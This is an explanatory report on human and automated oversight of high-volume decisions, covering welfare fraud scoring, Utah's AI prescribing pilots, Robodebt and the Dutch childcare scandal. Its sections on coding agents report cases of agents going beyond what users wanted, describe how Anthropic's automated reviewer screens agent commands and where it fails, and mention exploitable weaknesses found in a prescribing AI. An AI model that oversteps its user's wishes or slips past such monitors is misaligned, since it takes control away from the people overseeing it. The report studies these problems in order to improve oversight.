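The staffing figures are based on 12 minutes a file. At 25 minutes, the time that careful reviews took in the earlier example, full review needs 278 caseworkers. If claims grow to 10 million while the agency keeps its 133 caseworkers, a minister's promise that a person will look at every decision leaves 72 seconds for each claim. The caseworkers could instead spend 12 minutes on each of a tenth of the claims.

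### What a clean sample proves

The agency can estimate the system's error rate from a random sample of claims, and the sample size it needs hardly depends on how many claims it handles.

Suppose investigators check *n* random cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

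because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore below 3% after 100 clean cases and below 0.6% after 500. To check the first figure, assume that the true rate is exactly 3%. The chance of 100 clean cases in a row is then 0.97 to the hundredth power, or just under 5%.

One error in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. The rule also holds only if investigators notice every error in the files they check. If they notice only half, the limit doubles, and finding no errors in 100 cases shows only that the error rate is below about 6%.

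Small groups are harder to check. If delivery riders make 1% of claims, a random sample of 10,000 claims includes only about 100 of theirs. If the sample contained no errors, the agency could say that its overall error rate is below 0.03%, but only that the rate for riders is below 3%. The system could still be wrong about 300 of the 10,000 riders who claim each year. To get 500 riders from a random sample of all claims, investigators would need to open about 50,000 files, which takes almost seven people a year. If they sample only from riders' files, they need to open just 500, which takes 100 hours.

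Auditing 500 cases takes the same work whether the agency handles a million claims a year or a hundred million, so auditing scales far better than reviewing individual decisions. But an error rate of 0.6% means 6,000 wrong decisions a year at the lower volume and 600,000 at the higher one, and auditors correct only the errors in their sample.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year test of software that writes acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Patients give their medical history and upload photographs of their face to an app from the start-up Nolla Health. The software can prescribe only treatments that are applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

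In Utah's pilot of AI acne prescribing, physicians check each recommendation for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. For roughly the next 500 patients, they check each prescription after the software has issued it. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, instead reports that this second stage ends after the first 500 prescriptions, and that doctors will then review a sample.

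If doctors found nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the error rate would probably be below 3%. That rules out a very bad product, but at a rate just under 3%, about 15 of the next 500 patients would receive a wrong prescription before a doctor reviewed it. The company can probably accept that risk for an acne cream, since a patient can stop using it.

A clean record after 500 patients would lower the limit to 0.6%, or 0.5% if the stage runs to 600, but it wouldn't rule out rare harms. If the software seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance that none of the first 500 was harmed. And if 5% of patients had a skin tone that the software read badly, the 500 would include only about 25 of them, and a clean record would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 11% in that group.

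These limits also assume that later patients resemble the early ones. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL he would like to treat patients from the age of 13 one day, and the count would have to start again for them. He also said the company had tested the software on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If the software made no errors in those cases, that would put its error rate below 0.03%, provided the cases resembled those of real patients and somebody knew the right answer to each.

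The right answer can be hard to know in medicine, as Utah found in an earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agree with Doctronic's recommendations as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but it also means that a doctor's agreement or disagreement doesn't prove whether the AI is right.

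About three months into that pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a medical practitioner still had to authorise every request, so the record couldn't show what would happen once reviewers stopped checking every one. An outside team had also found weaknesses that someone could exploit by trying to mislead the system. A random sample of ordinary patients would be unlikely to reveal those weaknesses.

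Doctronic's stages are longer than Nolla's. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review renewals for 250 patients before issue and for the next 1,000 after issue, then 5–10% of renewals each month. Finding no errors in the first 250 cases would put the error rate below 1.2%, and finding none in all 1,250 would put it below 0.24%. The monthly percentage is less well designed because the strength of the check depends on the number of renewals. If Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month, 5% is only 50 cases, and finding no errors in them shows that the rate is below 6%. At 20,000 renewals, 5% is 1,000 cases, and finding no errors shows that the rate is below 0.3%. A fixed minimum number of cases would avoid weak checks in quiet months.

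### How programmers supervise software agents

Programmers already supervise software agents that make more decisions than they can examine. An agent plans a piece of work, writes the code and runs commands, and may take hundreds of steps in an afternoon. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they keep these agents under control.

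The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it, and split large jobs into small ones they could test separately. They rarely watched it work, partly because small jobs finished quickly. Afterwards they reviewed the code, which several found harder than reviewing their own. If they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else.

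One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or skimmed the code and trusted it if it passed its tests. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it all "looked legit".

Tests are the most promising of these shortcuts because a computer can run thousands of them with little human effort. But they catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for, and an agent that misunderstood the job may write tests with the same misunderstanding. The interviews can't show how many errors got past the developers. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company. All 17 spoke in July and August 2025, mostly about small tasks, and agents that work for hours leave much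 more to review.

Usage data cover far more people, though in less detail. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The high approval rate is partly sensible because most commands are harmless, but the contrast suggests that people examine one plan more carefully than the fiftieth request to run a command.

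People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Over the same period, they go from interrupting it in 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic explains that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong, which would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. The interruption rate alone doesn't show whether they intervene at the right moments.

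### AI as a reviewer

Anthropic tested whether another AI would be better than people at reviewing commands. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the AI reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). People stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the AI's rate stayed the same.

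The testers weren't risking their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product that the experiment favours. The company's data from real use also favour the AI reviewer. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. But users weren't randomly assigned to either arrangement, and an AI model graded the harm.

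Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that checks an agent's actions in two stages. A quick check stops anything that looks suspicious, and a slower one reconsiders only what the first stopped. The reviewer receives the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve something dangerous. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and hand over to a person.

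In an earlier test, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic advises against using the reviewer to replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

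An AI reviewer could read all one million of the agency's claims without the agency hiring 133 new caseworkers. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose the system and the reviewer are each wrong on 10% of claims, and the agency accepts the result when they agree and sends the claim to a caseworker when they disagree.

| Claims both get wrong | Claims on which they agree | Share of those that are wrong | Claims sent to a caseworker |
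|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (unrelated mistakes) | 820,000 | 1.2% | 180,000 |
| 50,000 (half of mistakes shared) | 900,000 | 5.6% | 100,000 |
| 100,000 (identical mistakes) | 1,000,000 | 10% | 0 |

The more mistakes two agents share, the less often they disagree, so a manager who watched only the disagreement rate would think the system was improving. One developer in the Microsoft interviews gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. That confidence is justified only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

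Two AI systems may share mistakes because they use the same underlying model or learned from similar data. Even unrelated models make the same mistakes if they read the same faulty file. The cleaner's tax record shows no wages for March because her employer reports late, and a second model can't detect this from the same record. The agency would gain more by giving the reviewer different information, such as the cleaner's bank statements, than by buying a model from another company. It should also hide the original score from the reviewer, much as Anthropic hides the agent's explanations.

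Adding a person doesn't guarantee an independent check either. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI missed 116 dangerous commands. People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, so if their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught only 6. Some commands were evidently hard for both to recognise. Having a person check everything the AI approved would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

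### When review can keep up

More reviewing helps only if reviewers can recognise errors. Gaube and colleagues make this a condition of effective error detection, along with having an intervention that works. A programmer can run a test, and a caseworker can compare a payslip with a tax record. But the caseworker has no equivalent check for whether the cleaner intended to deceive the agency, and hiring more caseworkers wouldn't create one.

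The reviewer's mistakes must also be reasonably independent of the system's. Otherwise, each new layer of review costs money, but the reviewers mostly approve the same errors.

If a decision can be reversed, it can be checked afterwards, which takes less work. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without asking its AI reviewer, because a programmer can inspect the changes and restore the old version. Deleting a company's live database needs a check beforehand. Similarly, the agency can check a sample of its payments afterwards, but somebody has to check every refusal that could make a family lose its home before it takes effect, however many such refusals there are.

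Finally, the outcome has to become known soon, because errors accumulate in the meantime. Suppose a software update makes the agency's system wrongly refuse an extra 500 people a week. If the agency learns what happened to refused claimants within a week, it can stop after about 500 wrong refusals, compared with about 13,000 if it takes six months. Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, which should quickly reveal a cream that irritates the skin, but the agency has no such routine for people it refuses.

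## Appeals, public approval and the power to stop a system

People wrongly refused by an agency already know it has made a mistake, and an appeal lets them say so. But the official who hears an appeal can usually change only that decision. Somebody else has to decide whether the agency should use the system at all, and when to switch it off.

### What an appeal needs

Suppose the cleaner gets a letter saying only that the agency has refused her claim "after assessing your circumstances". She doesn't know that software scored the claim, so she has no reason to suspect a faulty wage record. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a right to challenge such decisions, in addition to audits and other checks on whole systems. According to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), they think this right requires meaningful notice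 and explanation, an opportunity for human review, and a way to correct wrong outcomes.

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes recommendations for American government agencies, based on a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates. It recommends that a notice explain how the agency reached its decision and what the person must present to contest it. The cleaner's letter could mention the software, the missing March wages and the payslip that would settle the matter.

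The cleaner also needs reasons she can dispute. Some explanations tell people what to change to get a better result, which researchers call recourse. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) treats recourse as only part of contesting a decision. She doesn't need to change anything, because the agency's record is wrong. Landau and colleagues add that people must be able to raise legally relevant facts the software didn't use. If the law helps people in hardship, the official hearing the appeal has to consider an eviction notice even if the model has no input for one.

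The official who hears an appeal shouldn't start from the first decision. When the Cigna patient appealed the refusal to cover his vitamin D test, a second company doctor upheld it. The agency could send the cleaner's appeal to a different team, without the score or the first caseworker's notes.

Finally, relief has to come in time. A tribunal that rules for the cleaner after seven months can order the agency to pay her arrears, but by then she may have lost her flat. American law handles disputed credit card charges better. A customer has 60 days to write to the card company, which must settle the matter within two billing cycles, and she can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. Kaminski and Urban call a procedure with details fixed in advance a contestation rule, as distinct from a contestation standard, which grants the right to contest but leaves the details for later. The agency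 could adopt a rule of paying a claimant's rent for up to eight weeks while it decides her appeal. Some fraudsters would appeal just to get the eight weeks of rent, so the agency would have to weigh that cost against the evictions the rule prevents.

### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people. If 5% of them appeal and 80% of those win, the agency corrects 400 decisions and leaves 9,600 in place. A tribunal that decided every appeal correctly would correct only 100 more, while doubling the share who appeal would correct another 400 at the same success rate.

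Two reports from the research organisation KFF give figures for American health insurance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans in Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people, and counts requests for approval before treatment. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans bought through HealthCare.gov and counts claims made after treatment.

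| | Medicare Advantage requests | HealthCare.gov claims |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in 2024 | 4.1 million | About 85 million |
| Share appealed | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 80.7%, fully or partly | About 34% |
| Share of all denials reversed on appeal | About 9% | About 0.1% |

These figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved. A successful appeal may mean only that a doctor supplied a missing document. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of mistakes among Medicare Advantage denials that were not appealed is probably below 80%. But even if only 20% of those denials were mistakes, that would be about 725,000 uncorrected mistakes, nearly twice the roughly 380,000 denials that insurers reversed.

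Many people don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 survey, KFF found that 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

The appeal procedure may also affect how carefully insurers review a case. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. If a Medicare Advantage insurer stands by its denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. A federal watchdog has suggested that this encourages insurers to examine appeals more closely. That is plausible, but the two markets differ in many other ways.

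An agency can correct many more wrong decisions if it treats each successful appeal as evidence about other cases. Suppose 200 of the 400 successful appeals involve employers who report wages late, and the same problem caused half of the 10,000 wrong refusals. If the agency reopens every refusal that involves late wage reports, it can correct another 4,800 decisions without waiting for more appeals. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes going further by giving affected groups a right to contest a system together.

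Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the number of challenges, since a high rate may signal a faulty system. A low rate is much less informative, because people who don't understand a refusal, or can't take a day off work to fight it, may never appeal.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in July 2015 and expanded through an online system the following year. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator, the scheme was meant to recover benefits overpaid from the 2010–11 financial year onwards and relied heavily on "income averaging".

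Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13. She correctly reported no income while claiming. Averaging spread her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have earned A$1,000 in each, including those when she was unemployed. The department then treated part of her benefit as a debt.

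Under Robodebt, people could clear their names by producing payslips, but some had to find payslips that were several years old. If they didn't respond, the department used their average income. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator of a system should have to show that a contested decision is fair. Robodebt instead made people disprove debts for which the government had no real evidence.

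Many officials saw warnings about the scheme. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, and by the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. Tribunal members then ruled against averaging in numerous individual appeals, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions, and the government didn't appeal to the next level, where a ruling would have been public. The department could therefore keep sending the same letters to everyone else after losing individual appeals.

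Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the Robodebt scheme at any time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, could only investigate and recommend changes, and depended on officials for honest answers. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to a statement by Kate Chaney MP, *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), one was a senior social services official who intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The other, a manager in the department that ran the scheme, misled social services officials while they were preparing a cabinet submission in 2015. The NACC cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who initiated the scheme and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears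 Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC blamed failings in the departments for his not realising that their advice was misleading.

In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income, and the Federal Court ruled against the Robodebt scheme. By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, and that a settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020.

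In 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the Robodebt scheme "neither fair nor legal". *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the commission also criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt had no legal basis, but the highest Dutch administrative court for years upheld the tax authority's harsh treatment of parents who received childcare benefit. The authority paid the benefit in advance and checked later whether parents were entitled to it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the authority's risk model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, and how officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score.

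Being selected was dangerous because a parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share of the childcare costs might have to repay all of it. If officials decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused her a normal repayment plan. A better risk model would not have prevented the scandal, because many of the best-known cases began with a team of human investigators who suspected whole childminding agencies of fraud.

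Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the court accepted the tax authority's view that the law required full repayment. Before then, a parent could lose an appeal that met every condition listed earlier.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that the authority had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set her advice aside. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and also recommended compensation, but the authority didn't pay it at the time. Senior officials could have ended the practice, ministers could have ordered them to, and parliament could have changed the law.

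A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament for passing a law that left so little room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding its harsh application. The cabinet resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection regulator separately found that the authority's processing of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory.

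### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Both countries had officials who were supposed to check individual cases. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments should stop treating such officials as the main safeguard. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement that is "meaningful".

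Green first objects that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. Besides the studies of automation bias and bail judges discussed earlier, he cites an evaluation of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. He thinks explanations and training have not solved the problem.

Green also argues that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out the algorithm's limitations, the service called it only a "second opinion" for staff to review. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies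 that supplied the system deserved more of the blame than the officers who used it.

The argument about legitimacy is harder to test than the one about accuracy. Green's examples show officials using human review as a defence, but they don't show that governments would have dropped these systems without it. His claim about people's abilities also looks a little too broad now. The law students in the Los Angeles simulation caught most of their assistant's mistakes, and Green acknowledges that the call screeners in Allegheny County were an exception. But these successes depended on what reviewers could check, and few laws require an agency to test that.

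Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. In the first, an agency must explain in writing why it should use an algorithm for a particular kind of decision. He argues that some uses should be banned however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, whether to use an algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests have shown that the algorithm can be trusted.

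| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it also has to show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing this first with laypeople, because those experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the staff who will do the job. The hypothetical agency would have to show that its caseworkers correct more errors than they introduce.

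In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before a city department can use surveillance technology, it must report on the proposed uses and effects, and the city council must discuss the report in public and vote. National agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, as American agencies do when they write regulations.

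### Would approval have helped?

Waiting for approval causes extra errors if the new system is better than the old one. If a new model would reduce the agency's errors from 100,000 to 85,000 a year, a nine-month approval process means 11,250 extra errors. But if the new model would add 15,000 errors a year and nobody would notice for four years, refusing approval prevents 60,000. Green's method also sets a stricter standard for algorithms than for people, because an agency whose staff decide badly without software can carry on without justifying anything.

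Robodebt shows why publication matters as much as the vote. Ministers approved the scheme on misleading advice. If the department had published a worked example of averaging, any welfare lawyer could have pointed out the mistake before the first letter went out.

The Dutch case is more troubling for Green's proposal. Elected politicians passed the strict law, and after a widely publicised benefits fraud in 2013 many of them demanded tougher enforcement. A vote that year might well have approved the system. Families accused of fraud are few and unpopular, so a majority can easily ignore them. Landau and colleagues recommend involving the people a system will affect, and lawyers who represent them, from the first discussion. This makes it more likely that somebody will describe what a repayment demand does to a family, but it doesn't give those families a veto.

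Public approval of a system does not correct its mistakes in individual cases. A council that approves a system making a million decisions a year with a 10% error rate accepts 100,000 mistakes a year without knowing who will suffer them. The people affected by those mistakes still need a way to appeal, so Kaminski and Urban are right to want an individual right to appeal as well as control of the whole system.

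### Control after approval

Officials approve a particular version of a system, but the agency will soon want to change it. Landau and colleagues recommend new tests after any non-trivial modification. The agency should count a new threshold, a supplier's update to a language model, or a rewritten instruction to that model as non-trivial.

The agency can run 5,000 old claims with known answers through both the old and updated versions. Suppose each version gets 500 wrong, but only 350 of those claims are the same. The error rate hasn't changed, but the update has corrected 150 errors and introduced 150 new ones. If most of the new errors are in claims from delivery riders, the agency should seek fresh approval before using the update.

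An agency also needs a log of each decision that records the data as they stood at the time, the model version, the threshold, the output, what the caseworker saw and the reason she gave. Landau and colleagues say an agency must be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it. A language model may give a different answer to the same input, so the agency should also keep the original output. After a faulty update, the agency can use the log to find everyone affected.

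Green wants agencies to track whether staff override a system differently for different racial groups. Agencies should also use their audits to estimate the rate of wrongful refusals in each group, and decide in advance what rate would make them stop using the system. Otherwise, managers will be tempted to explain away each bad result.

A named official, with a deputy, should have the power to stop refusals without asking permission. The official shouldn't report to managers who need the system's savings to meet their budgets. Landau and colleagues also call for an "off-ramp", a way to give up automation even after spending heavily on it. The agency has to plan for this, because its 16 caseworkers can review only about 2,300 of the more than 19,000 claims that arrive each week.

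For a short halt, the official could leave payments running and have the agency pay flagged claims provisionally. The system flags about 1,150 fraudulent claims a week, so paying them at £200 each would cost about £230,000. Suppose she suspects that an update is wrongly refusing an extra 500 honest people a week, at £1,000 of harm each, or £500,000 in total. Stopping refusals is then worthwhile if she thinks there is at least a 46% chance that she is right. The halt would also spare the honest people whom the agency refuses in an ordinary week, so she should act on even weaker evidence.

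## When the people affected hold different values

The official who decides whether to stop refusals relies on estimates that refusing an honest tenant does £1,000 of harm and paying a fraudster does £200. No audit can show that these figures are right. Someone who fears that fraud will turn the public against benefits altogether might put both at £1,000, and would see a much weaker case for stopping. The agency's system applies the same figures to everyone, including people who would have chosen different ones.

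### The value judgment in a threshold

Suppose that a system's probabilities are accurate and that it can only refuse a claim or pay it. If a claim has probability *p* of being fraudulent, a refusal hurts an honest person with probability 1 − *p*, and a payment rewards a fraudster with probability *p*. Let *x* be the harm of a false positive and *y* the harm of a false negative. Refusing costs (1 − *p*)*x* on average and paying costs *py*, so refusing does less harm when *p* is above

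*t* = *x*/(*x* + *y*)

People in the north of the country think a wrongful accusation is four times as bad as a missed fraud, so their threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for checking predicted probabilities, uses the same example. People in the south think the two errors are equally bad, so their threshold is 0.5. The government compromises on two-thirds, the right threshold for someone who thinks a wrongful accusation is twice as bad as a missed fraud.

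The next table shows what the compromise does to 1,000 claims at each score. It measures harm by each region's own values and counts one missed fraud as 1.

| Region and score | National rule | Harm under the national rule | Harm under the region's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, 0.7 | Refuse | 1,200 | 700 |
| North, 0.6 | Pay | 600 | 600 |
| South, 0.7 | Refuse | 300 | 300 |
| South, 0.6 | Pay | 600 | 400 |

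A northern claimant who scores 0.7 loses her rent money, although by her region's values the agency should have paid her. In the south, the agency pays claims that most people there would want it to refuse. A more accurate model would give fewer claims a middling score, so the compromise would affect fewer people, but the model couldn't show which region was right.

The agency's existing threshold of 0.30 also implies a value judgment. It makes sense only if missing a fraud is about 2.3 times as bad as flagging an honest person (0.7/0.3). That is reasonable when a flag means that a caseworker opens the file and the money arrives a day late. If the system refused flagged claims outright, keeping the threshold at 0.30 would mean treating the refusal of an honest tenant as less than half as bad as paying a fraudster. With the official's figures of £1,000 for refusing an honest tenant and £200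 for paying a fraudster, the threshold for a refusal would be 0.83.

### Measures of fairness that conflict

People can agree on how bad each error is and still disagree about how the errors should fall on different groups. Suppose that the agency's system performs like this for two groups of claimants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 20,000 | 5,000 |
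| Fraudulent claims flagged | 12,000 (60%) | 3,000 (60%) |
| Honest claims flagged | 12,000 (15%) | 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 50% |

The system catches the same share of fraud in both groups, and a flag is equally reliable in both. But an honest person in group A is nearly five times as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group B. Some people would call this fair because a flag means the same thing for everyone, while others would call it unfair because an honest person's risk of being flagged depends on their group.

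The agency can't satisfy both. If *b* is the share of a group's claims that are fraudulent, *s* the share of fraud that the system catches and *v* the share of flags that are correct, the false positive rate must be

*b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

When *b* differs between groups, at least one of the other three numbers must differ too, unless the system makes no false accusations or catches no fraud. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related one in 2016. A higher threshold for group A would protect its honest members, but the agency would catch less of that group's fraud and hold the two groups to different standards.

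DWP's figures show the same pattern for non-UK nationals, who are flagged more often but with about equal reliability. The arithmetic also depends on the fraud rates being accurate. If investigators have looked harder at group A, its recorded rate may be too high, and the agency should correct that before choosing between measures.

Equal rates don't guarantee equal benefit either. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) points out that people differ in how much each kind of error matters to them, so a system can meet a statistical standard of fairness and still leave some of them worse off.

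### How much values differ

The best-known international evidence comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't avoid a crash. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2024) describes answers from millions of people in 233 countries and territories, which differed substantially between cultures. People in most places preferred to save more lives, but they differed in how strongly they favoured the young over the old. The participants were volunteers with internet access, and their answers about crashes provide little evidence of what people value in decisions about benefit fraud.

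The World Values Survey, which has interviewed people around the world since the 1980s, has better samples and asks more ordinary questions. It finds large differences between countries in attitudes to religion, divorce and authority. Diaz and Madaio add that public opinion varies widely within countries, for example on the death penalty in the United States.

Research on fairness judgments shows that people can use the same word to mean different things. Diaz and Madaio cite a comparison of AI ethics statements in which institutions shared the goals of fairness and transparency but differed on how to put them into practice. They also cite work from India, where caste and religion affect who is treated unfairly and where measures derived from American discrimination law fit poorly.

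A question from a 2006 international survey comes closer to the agency's problem. The survey asked people whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to let a guilty one go free. In Britain, 52% thought convicting the innocent was worse and 30% thought freeing the guilty was (ARK, *Role of Government IV, ISSP, Britain, 2006*). In Ireland, the figures were 70% and 20% (ARK, *ISSP Ireland*). A rule that suited the majority in either country would still have gone against the values of a large minority.

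Lawyers have traditionally followed William Blackstone, the English jurist who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Uhl (2023), in *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free*, links this to convicting only with at least 90% certainty, which is close to the formula's 91% (10/11). Other writers have proposed ratios from 1 to 5,000, which would put the threshold between 50% and 99.98%. But in surveys of more than 12,000 Americans, 63% rated convicting an innocent person and letting a guilty one go free as equally harmful, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*.

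These views also change. Uhl reports that between 1985 and 2006, the share of people who thought convicting the innocent was worse fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points across the countries surveyed, and by 14.5 points in the United Kingdom. A threshold that matched public opinion when officials set it may no longer do so twenty years later.

The people most affected by a benefits system may want something different from everyone else. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked Americans to choose between public servants who would take eight weeks to decide a claim and an AI that would be faster but wrongly reject more people. On average, participants accepted an increase of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections for each week saved, while participants in a similar British study accepted 5 points.

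Claimants in both countries were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, but the gap was modest, at about 6 points on a 100-point scale. A third study, which asked people to choose between two AI systems, gave less consistent results. More worryingly, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI, even in the British study, where the researchers paid participants for accurate guesses. Having claimed benefits in the past or knowing a claimant didn't clearly make their guesses more accurate. British claimants guessed non-claimants' views almost exactly.

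### Whose values language models reflect

If a language model's instructions are to refuse only where the evidence is clear, its training partly determines the threshold for "clear".

Early tests found that this training favoured some groups. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which OpenAI's models gave answers typical of Western Europe by default. When researchers asked the models to answer as someone from a particular country, the answers matched that country better for more than 70% of countries.

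Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested advice instead of survey answers. Three models received ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, from users in ten countries. Two other models rated how individualist the advice was, from 1 to 5. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local answers to the World Values Survey would suggest, and in Nigeria it was 1.85 points more. In Japan it was 0.43 points less individualist, perhaps because the models had learned an outdated stereotype.

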